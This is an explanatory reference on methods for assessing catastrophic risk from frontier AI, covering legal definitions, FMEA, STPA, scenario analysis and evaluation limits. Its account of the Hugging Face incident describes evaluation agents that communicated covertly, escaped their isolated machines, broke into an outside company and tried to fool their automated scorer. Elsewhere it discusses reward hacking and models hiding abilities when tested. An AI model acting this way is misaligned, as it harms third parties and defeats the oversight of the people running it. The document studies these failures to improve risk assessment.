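# Assessing the risk of unintended catastrophe in advanced AI development

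## What a risk assessment is and what makes one robust

A catastrophic risk assessment of an AI system is a judgement of how likely the system is to contribute to mass casualties, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control, and how bad the outcome would be. The systems in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their developers do most of the assessments themselves, sometimes with outside testers, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to require them. The methods come largely from nuclear power, aerospace and the chemical industry, where engineers can usually list the ways a plant or an aircraft can fail. Much of the difficulty in assessing frontier AI arises because nobody can yet draw up such a list for a system that does almost any task it is given.

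### Risk, hazard and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property, infrastructure or society. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as high voltage, a pathogen or, in AI, a model's skill at finding flaws in software. Severity is the amount of harm, likelihood is its probability, and risk combines the two. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety. They prefer it to the broader definition in the standard ISO 31000, which counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including good effects.

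The same hazard can pose very different risks depending on the circumstances. A pathogen is far more likely to harm people in a school canteen than in a locked freezer. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat an AI model's capabilities as sources of risk, with any harm depending on what people do with them and how well the targets defend themselves.

Assessors usually combine likelihood and severity by multiplying them. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people comes to an expected 10 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills exactly 10 people every year. But the first hazard will look harmless in nearly every year, so for catastrophes an assessor needs to report likelihood and severity separately. It also matters which risk the numbers describe. Inherent risk is the level before safeguards, and residual risk is the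 level after them. Many AI developers instead report marginal risk, which is the difference from some baseline, such as a rival's model already on the market. A model's marginal risk can be very small even when the total risk is large.

### Testing, assessing and accepting

Discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish between testing a model, assessing the risk from it, and deciding whether to accept that risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a case that helps to separate them, in which criminal groups use a model to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages for ransomware attacks on small firms.

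A test shows what the model can do under laboratory conditions, such as how often its malware works. To turn that result into a risk estimate, assessors must also estimate how many groups would use the model, how often they would attack, how much more often they would succeed and what each success would cost. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100 groups each attack twice a year, that a successful attack costs $1 million, and that the model raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. Expected losses rise from $10 million to $20 million a year. With 1,000 groups, they rise from $100 million to $200 million, although the test score is the same. Neither the score nor the estimate is enough to decide whether the model's benefits, such as helping small firms with their accounts, justify the extra loss. That decision also depends on values and on the alternatives.

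The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, separates these steps. Developers who sign the code test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. AI researchers call a test an "evaluation", but in the ISO standards "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with criteria for acceptability. The code's glossary includes the decision about acceptability in "assessment", but in this report assessment ends with the estimate and its uncertainty.

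In practice, many developers skip the middle step and go straight from a test result to a decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as relying mostly on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The code allows this, since it calls for risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. Skipping the step takes less work and may be defensible while the estimates are poor, but it leaves out the attackers and defenders, who changed the answer by a factor of ten in the ransomware example.

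### What counts as catastrophic, and as unintended

California has put numbers on the word. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk under the Act is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

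- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a model that worked alongside other software but did not contribute materially.

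Summaries often shorten the first threshold to 50 deaths, as Jackson and colleagues do in a footnote, but under the actual wording an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody also qualifies. In other ways the definition is narrower than it looks. A billion-dollar cyberattack that human criminals direct using a model appears to fall outside it, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. A thousand separate million-dollar frauds also fall outside it, as does a model that permanently escapes its developer's control but has not yet hurt anyone or destroyed anything.

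The EU code instead sorts risks by type and names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Here, a catastrophic outcome means harm on the scale of mass casualties, damage of a billion dollars or more, or lasting loss of human control, whether or not Californian law would cover it. Such an outcome could injure 51 people or harm everyone alive, a difference in scale of more than 100 million times, so two assessments of "catastrophic risk" may cover quite different parts of that range.

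An "unintended" catastrophe is one that the developer did not intend. The immediate cause may be an accident, such as an AI agent shutting down the wrong part of a power grid by mistake. It may also be a misaligned model, which pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend, or a malicious user who causes harm deliberately. The California legislature grouped these causes similarly in its findings for SB 53, which refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". A risk assessment considers them together because they all follow from the decision to build or release the model, which the assessment exists to inform. The term excludes cases in which a state or company deliberately builds an AI weapon and uses it as planned.

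### Why catastrophe is harder to assess than ordinary risk

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with AI, which has no comparable record. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to validate a risk model would defeat its purpose. Assessors can check parts of a model, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps a novice hacker with the result of a controlled trial, but nobody has been able to check a whole model.

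The second difficulty is that some of the harm may be permanent. Society learns to manage ordinary risks through failures. When a bridge collapses, engineers change the design, and later bridges are safer. The characteristics of a systemic risk listed in the European Commission's code include that it may be difficult or impossible to reverse and that it may materialise faster than anyone can respond. When a risk has both characteristics, what people learn from the first failure may come too late to be useful.

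A risk model usually describes one attack path against one assumed state of defence. Attackers and defenders adapt within months and more capable models appear, so the estimate soon goes out of date. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues generally thought that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough, and that new evidence, such as the release of a much stronger model, should also trigger an update. They doubted that the field has the staff and money to keep up.

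A risk assessment can contain two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Randomness is variation that remains however much anyone learns, like the roll of a fair die. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is a gap in knowledge that evidence could narrow, like not knowing whether the die is fair, and most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this kind.

### A working definition of robustness

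Writers on AI risk use "robust" loosely. In the EU code, it describes safeguards that withstand attack. Ziosi and colleagues discuss Robust Decision Making, a technique from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures. Jackson and colleagues use the word for risk models that stay useful when the data are bad. This reference defines an assessment as robust if its conclusion would still hold despite the errors most likely to be in it. Five kinds of error matter most.

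1. A failure that nobody listed. An assessor who models six routes to disaster has estimated the risk from six routes. Experts at the workshop warned that many current methods may therefore amount to lower bounds on the total. A lower bound can help to rank safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

2. Wrong input numbers. The probabilities that go into a risk model often come from thin data or from judgement. Small changes in them can produce large changes in the result, and an assessor who never varies the inputs will not find out.

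3. A wrong model or theory. The inputs can be right and the way of combining them wrong. Suppose an attack has two steps and an attacker with AI help manages each with a probability of 10%. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If the same underlying skill decides both, the figure is close to 10%. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence and can rarely justify it, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

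4. A system that behaves differently under test. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then hide an ability or behave better than it would in use. More tests of the same kind would only repeat the mistake.

5. An assessor with an interest in the answer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits which found that many "external" ones were external in name only: the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

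The definition concerns the conclusion more than the exact number. Suppose a developer concludes that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If the developer's estimate is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion holds even if the true probability is ten times higher. If the estimate is 1 in 2,000, the same error makes the true probability 1 in 200, and the conclusion is wrong. The EU code similarly requires developers to build a safety margin into the acceptance decision, to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that someone circumvents. Alarming conclusions can also be robust, as can modest ones, such as that one safeguard reduces risk more than another. Two risk models may give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

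Some assessments are more robust than others, but none is completely robust, because nobody can prove that a list of possible failures has no gaps. One error can also lead to another. If a model hides an ability, one of the assessment's input numbers will be wrong, and an assessor who hopes for good news has little reason to look for more failures to add to the list.

### No agreed state of the art

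Developers who sign the European Commission's code promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model and estimate risk. The code's glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which gives a developer little help in choosing a method. Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. The experts did not settle what would count as validating a risk model or how often to update one. They came closest to agreeing that the field needs several models of the same risk, with different assumptions, because no single model is trustworthy enough.

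Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, also find, from a legal perspective, that neither the AI Act nor the code specifies how to determine which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. This corroboration is weaker than it seems, since the two papers share three authors and Jackson and colleagues cite the memo for the point. Still, a single agreed method would refute them, and neither paper reports one. Eder and colleagues propose that a measure should qualify if developers can feasibly adopt it, its burden is proportionate to its effect, and outsiders can verify it, with the EU's AI Office making the formal assessment. Without such a procedure, a developer who relies on a few in-house guesses and one who builds a detailed probabilistic model could both claim to meet the requirement, and the AI Office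 would have no agreed standard for distinguishing them.

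## Which failures are looked for and how they are found

Developers can only estimate the probability of failures that somebody has thought of, whichever method they use. Assessors therefore start with failure modes, the ways a system, its safeguards or its operators can go wrong. Four kinds matter most for frontier AI: misuse that the developer failed to prevent, misaligned action by a model, loss of oversight as AI systems take over AI research, and accidents caused by interactions between parts. One incident can involve several kinds.

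### Four kinds of failure

In misuse, an attacker gains access to a model, gets past its safeguards and obtains help that raises the chance of a successful attack. Assessors call that increase "uplift". The attacker intends the harm, but the developer fails earlier, for example by releasing a model with weak safeguards or overlooking suspicious activity on an account.

The path to harm is shorter for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can no longer monitor users or cut them off. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says retraining such a model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He says a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 that people have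 altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assesses an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced outsider could get it to do after further training. Assessors can judge a closed model as its developer runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

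A model can take misaligned actions without a malicious user. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results, and a model can learn to earn the reward using methods the developer would have forbidden. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Most cases are minor, such as finding the answers to a test on a public website. Reward hacking becomes dangerous when the model has access to real systems, the forbidden method does serious damage, and no safeguard stops it in time. A model may also have acquired goals, not just methods, that its developer did not want. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides misalignment into eight pathways in its risk reporting.

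Loss of oversight happens more slowly. A developer hands more of its research to AI systems, which write the code, run the experiments and check one another's results. Staff read a shrinking share of the work and depend on AI summaries for the rest. If the systems share a flaw, they may pass it on to the next model and to the monitoring tools that should catch it. Any catastrophe would come later, through a model that people can no longer check.

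The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of accidents caused by interaction in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways operators neither planned nor can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. In such systems, several small faults can combine into a disaster that none would cause alone. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. In an AI equivalent, a power company's forecasting, trading and grid-control agents might all follow their instructions, but react to one another within seconds and black out a region.

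### What assessments cover and what they leave out

Assessments cover misuse best, at least for a few kinds of weapon. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that AI companies and government institutes, such as those in the US and Britain, are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risk. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies should give conventional terrorism similar importance. If a group used a model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, the attack would also appear to fall outside all three clauses of California's SB 53, however many people it killed.

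IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which two research groups at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 categories of risk. When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which has no counterpart among the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must consider. The 24 categories also include discrimination and loss of privacy, so a longer list is not necessarily better for assessing catastrophes.

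Developers increasingly look for misaligned action too, usually by testing one model at a time. Loss of oversight is harder to test for because it depends on the company as much as on the model, and no test of a model can show whether staff still read the code it writes. Testing is probably weakest for accidents of interaction. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that it is difficult to predict how several AI systems will behave together by studying each in isolation. A damaging incident at OpenAI in July 2026 demonstrated this.

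### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by launching tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs themselves. Each agent had to extract a hidden string, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, on isolated virtual machines without internet access. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

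Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They began to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, and they gained access to the internet, which they used to break into Hugging Face's systems and take a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its agents.

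METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from these messages and from the reasoning the models write out as they work. Inferring motives this way doesn't require assuming that the agents have feelings or consciousness.

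METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the automated scorer. The first reports had given a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a month later OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a primary driver. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the benchmark's published description led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

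If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, locking the answers away would have prevented the behavior. But attempts to fool a scorer could recur in any test where a model can reason about how it will be judged.

METR's report describes several limits to its evidence. OpenAI chose the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and could redact non-public information, although METR states that it knows of no unmarked redaction that affected its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Even investigators who were alert to the danger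 therefore lost some oversight of their AI assistants, but METR judged that a similar investigation without them would have been completely infeasible in the time.

The incident was clearly misaligned action rather than misuse, since no person wanted the attack to happen. *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, a commentary by the economist Kenneth Rogoff based on the earlier account of the motive, argues that the models had broken no explicit rule and that the real cause was human error. But METR found that the agents had been instructed to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent held back until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that the agents acted "of their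 own volition". That may well be true, but misalignment as defined here does not require volition; it is enough that OpenAI did not intend the means the agents used.

Rogoff is right that people made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. An internal team saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know of the message board or grasp its importance. According to OpenAI, its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it covered these tests. That claim is about the August monitoring system, which OpenAI had used the incident to improve, so it probably overstates how well the July version would have performed.

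The accident also arose partly from interaction. By pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. The shared service that let them communicate had not failed, because its makers never designed it to keep users apart. OpenAI suspects that the agents' tendency to collaborate came from training on legitimate teamwork. Perrow's theory fits only partly, because some components did fail, including software with security flaws that its makers did not know about. The system was also not tightly coupled throughout, since OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sightings and the break-in. The accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because an organisation that passed on its warnings might have prevented it.

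Safety engineers would call the incident a precursor, an event that could have led to a catastrophe if more had gone wrong. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. There were other such cases. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of American and Australian company and government systems during 2026. The Gazette's one-line tally does not separate serious intrusions from minor ones. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was limited to one model.

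### Searching part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. A team lists the ways each part can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. It then scores each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which determines what it fixes first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by including failures that start in data, software tools, staff procedures or governance, as well as failures of communication between agents.

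Detection scores can sometimes come from experiments. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how AI agents respond when a software tool goes wrong. Agents treated an explicit error from the tool as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8% of 374 trials. Even the lower figure may overstate how often agents noticed the error, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked.

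A simple FMEA for an office agent might look like this. The scores are invented and run from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice.

| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an explicit error | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Tool returns a plausible wrong value | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Agent breaks into an outside system | 1 | 10 | 7 | 70 |

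The team would fix the wrong values before the break-in, although the break-in is the only failure here that could become a catastrophe. If one member persuaded the others to raise the break-in's occurrence score from 1 to 2, its product would double to 140 and it would move to the top. Few teams have the data to settle such an argument. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which works through an FMEA for software that finds lesions in medical scans, warns that subjective scoring can make the product vary widely.

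FMEA is better at finding faults in parts than at finding bad combinations of parts. An analyst at OpenAI could have correctly scored the shared service as highly reliable, because it worked as designed.

### Searching for unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands and faulty feedback instead of broken parts. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed it for systems in which a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the possibility of such losses as a reason to use STPA on AI.

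The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. Each controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to some process and receives feedback from it. For every command, the analyst asks when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be hazardous. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might make that mistake. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists missing feedback and a false picture of the process among the possible reasons.

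OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July is a good example. The controllers were the leaders handling the security problem of 5 July, and the command was to restart the evaluations. The command was unsafe because the agents still tended to seek forbidden channels and could find new ones. The leaders had a wrong picture of the process because the problem looked like an ordinary security fault and they had not received the observations from late May. The analyst would turn this into a rule that nobody may restart an evaluation until someone has explained how the agents got out. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

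*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns one hazard into a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed a model's actual abilities and autonomy. OpenAI's tests would have failed that requirement before any agent misbehaved, because they combined highly capable models with reduced safeguards.

The example benefits from hindsight. Before the incident, an analyst would have drawn the agents as separate boxes with no lines between them, because that was how OpenAI meant them to work. STPA can expose a missing feedback line between two known teams, but it has more trouble finding a channel that the agents create themselves.

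### Searching by aspect and by scenario

Wisakanto and colleagues' aspect-oriented hazard analysis is meant to help assessors find hazards beyond those they already have in mind. It starts from a taxonomy of aspects of an AI system, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, meaning the actions open to it in its surroundings. Assessors sample combinations of these aspects and ask what harm each combination could cause in various areas of society. For example, a model with long-term planning ability, detailed knowledge of water treatment and permission to place orders with suppliers might lead them to consider contamination of a city's water, even if no one had raised it before. They then trace the path from the aspects to the harm and from the harm back to the aspects.

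Assessors have to sample because there are too many combinations to examine them all. Three headings with 20 entries each give 8,000 combinations, and adding 20 areas of harm would give 160,000. The results therefore depend on how assessors choose the sample.

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has happened and explain how. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026, which Casper, a co-author, described to the Harvard Gazette. It supposes an act of terrorism in which AI helped to cause harm on the scale of SB 53's thresholds. Casper and his co-authors concluded that the model involved would probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one, because a closed model with the full range of available safeguards is hard to misuse consistently. Casper estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, so the exercise also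 gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. A pre-mortem can make people take an uncomfortable possibility seriously, but it explores only the disaster it assumes, so assessors who started from terrorism would have had no reason to consider something like the Hugging Face incident.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose an ongoing process for imagining catastrophes and estimating their risks. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results before the cycle starts again. The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta, an event with no historical record.

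The formal model comes from insurance. If events arrive at random and the *i*th causes a loss *Zᵢ*, the total loss by time *t* is *X(t) = Z₁ + … + Z_N(t)*, where *N(t)* is the number of events up to that time. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. Suppose (with invented figures) that recorded AI incidents cost $100 million a year. The scenario writers describe a new kind of failure, and the underwriters expect it once in 200 years at a cost of $60 billion. This failure adds $300 million to the expected annual loss, so a forecast based on the record alone would have been too low by a factor of four.

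Carpenter and colleagues want the team that writes the scenarios to be independent of the team that prices them, because a writer who also set the price might grow attached to the story and overrate it. They also expect detailed scenarios to moderate some fears by exposing implausible steps in how a disaster would unfold. They prove that, in their model and under assumptions about the cost of producing and evaluating scenarios, the process gives better estimates than the historical record does. This does not establish that real underwriters can price events for which they have no data.

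Their model sorts possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. More rounds of speculation move events out of the last group, but no one can count how many remain there.

### The completeness problem

Each of these methods produces a list of possible failures, but none can show that the list is complete. Suppose an assessor finds six routes to catastrophe and shows that each has a yearly probability below 1 in a million. Together the six contribute less than 6 in a million, but the assessor could still underestimate the system's total risk by missing other routes, and studying the six more closely would not reduce the risk from those.

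Nuclear and aerospace engineers face this problem too, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that it is worse for AI because the system itself can discover new failure paths. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent days looking for weaknesses and found some that the software's makers had missed. A list of failures that was complete for one model may therefore be incomplete for a more capable successor running on the same computers.

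Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that anyone who warns of catastrophe should spell out the pathway. Much of the Hugging Face incident does look familiar, since flawed software and unheeded warnings appear in many ordinary security breaches. If most AI failures are like that, existing checklists will catch a large share of them, which is a reason to be less worried. But the incident also involved hundreds of agents with different tasks working together against a scorer, which was not an ordinary failure, and nobody can spell out the pathway to a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

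Assessors can try to address the completeness problem with structured coverage, such as a taxonomy or a control diagram. This leads them to consider cases they would otherwise have skipped and shows outsiders where they looked. Broad categories can cover every case, since every catastrophe either involves a person who intended harm or does not, but nobody can show that a category that broad has a probability below 1 in a million. To support a low estimate, assessors have to break the categories down into specific mechanisms, and gaps reappear at that level.

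Safeguards that work whatever the cause of a failure would reduce the need for a complete list of possible failures. An isolated machine, for example, should contain an agent regardless of why it tries to leave. OpenAI had tested such a safeguard, but the agents got out through flaws that the tests had missed, so the list of ways the safeguard could fail was also incomplete.

Another approach is to have independent teams look for failures. Each team can find failures the others missed, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds 20 failure modes, another finds 25 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. The teams have found 35 different failure modes, so about 15 remain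 undiscovered by this estimate.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose the teams had the same training and read the same papers, and all 20 of the first team's failures also appear on the second team's list. The estimate falls to 25, the number they have found, and the list looks complete because both teams miss the same failures. Teams that rely on the same AI model for their analysis would run this risk even if they never spoke to each other.

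Independent investigators also need access. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to investigate the root causes of agent misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the planned remedies or how the company handled the early warnings, so OpenAI's own account is still the only one available on those questions.

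The remaining reply is to accept that the list has gaps and add a reserve for them, as builders add a contingency sum to a budget. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody can foresee. A reserve stops the assessor from treating unlisted failures as impossible, but its size is hard to justify. An assessor could count how many past incidents had causes that were on nobody's list, but most of those incidents would be small and may be a poor guide to catastrophes.

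A reserve set as a percentage of the listed risk shrinks when that risk falls, even if nobody has done anything about the unlisted failures. Suppose the listed failures have a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and the assessor adds 50%, or 1 in 2,000, for unlisted ones. If new safeguards then cut the listed risk to 1 in 100,000, the reserve falls to 1 in 200,000. If the assessor keeps the reserve at 1 in 2,000, it becomes 50 times the listed risk, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on a number that no one has measured.

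## What tests of a model can and cannot show about risk

Once assessors have listed possible failures, they need to find out whether a particular model could cause them. Much of their evidence comes from tests that developers and outside groups run before the model's release.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act in different ways, such as whether it deletes files that its user wanted to keep. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it, ideally by randomly assigning them to work with or without it.

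In the earlier ransomware example, the malware test was a capability evaluation, and an uplift study could show whether the model raises the criminals' success rate. A propensity evaluation would add less, apart from showing how often the model refuses to help, because the criminals decide what to ask for. Propensity evaluations matter much more for misaligned action, where nobody asks for the harm.

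*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's ability to complete a task shows little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its surroundings would let the harm happen. The paper therefore argues for assessing the system as people will use it, since a safeguard that works with one set of permissions may never have been tested with another. Jackson and colleagues also model the risk from whole systems, including tools and interfaces, rather than from an AI model alone.

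### From a failed task to a low risk

Developers often argue that a model failed a dangerous task and that the risk is therefore low. A pass is easier to interpret, because a model that completes the task within the rules has shown that it can. A failure supports the conclusion only if four premises hold:

1. The task represents what an attacker, or the model itself, would have to do in the real world.
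2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model did not behave differently because it recognised the test.
4. Later tools or training will not change the result.

If each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. The risk might still be low if one were false, but the test would no longer be a good reason to think so.

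The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's results in tests before release and its real-world usefulness or risk. Tests may be too narrow, models may have seen the questions in training, and test conditions may differ from those in use. Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The gap can make a model look less dangerous than it is, or more dangerous, as happened in the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices.

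### A laboratory trial with novices

The best AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025 they ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

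Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

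That result is compatible with real uplift, because so few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12.3%. That rise would matter a great deal to a biosecurity assessor.

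Results on the individual tasks were more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still decent evidence against an uplift as large as tenfold from these models for people like the participants.

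The models helped novices less in the trial than their good scores on written tests had suggested. This may be partly because experts wrote the test questions using technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. But the trial may have understated how much the models could help someone more skilled at using AI. The participants had only four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

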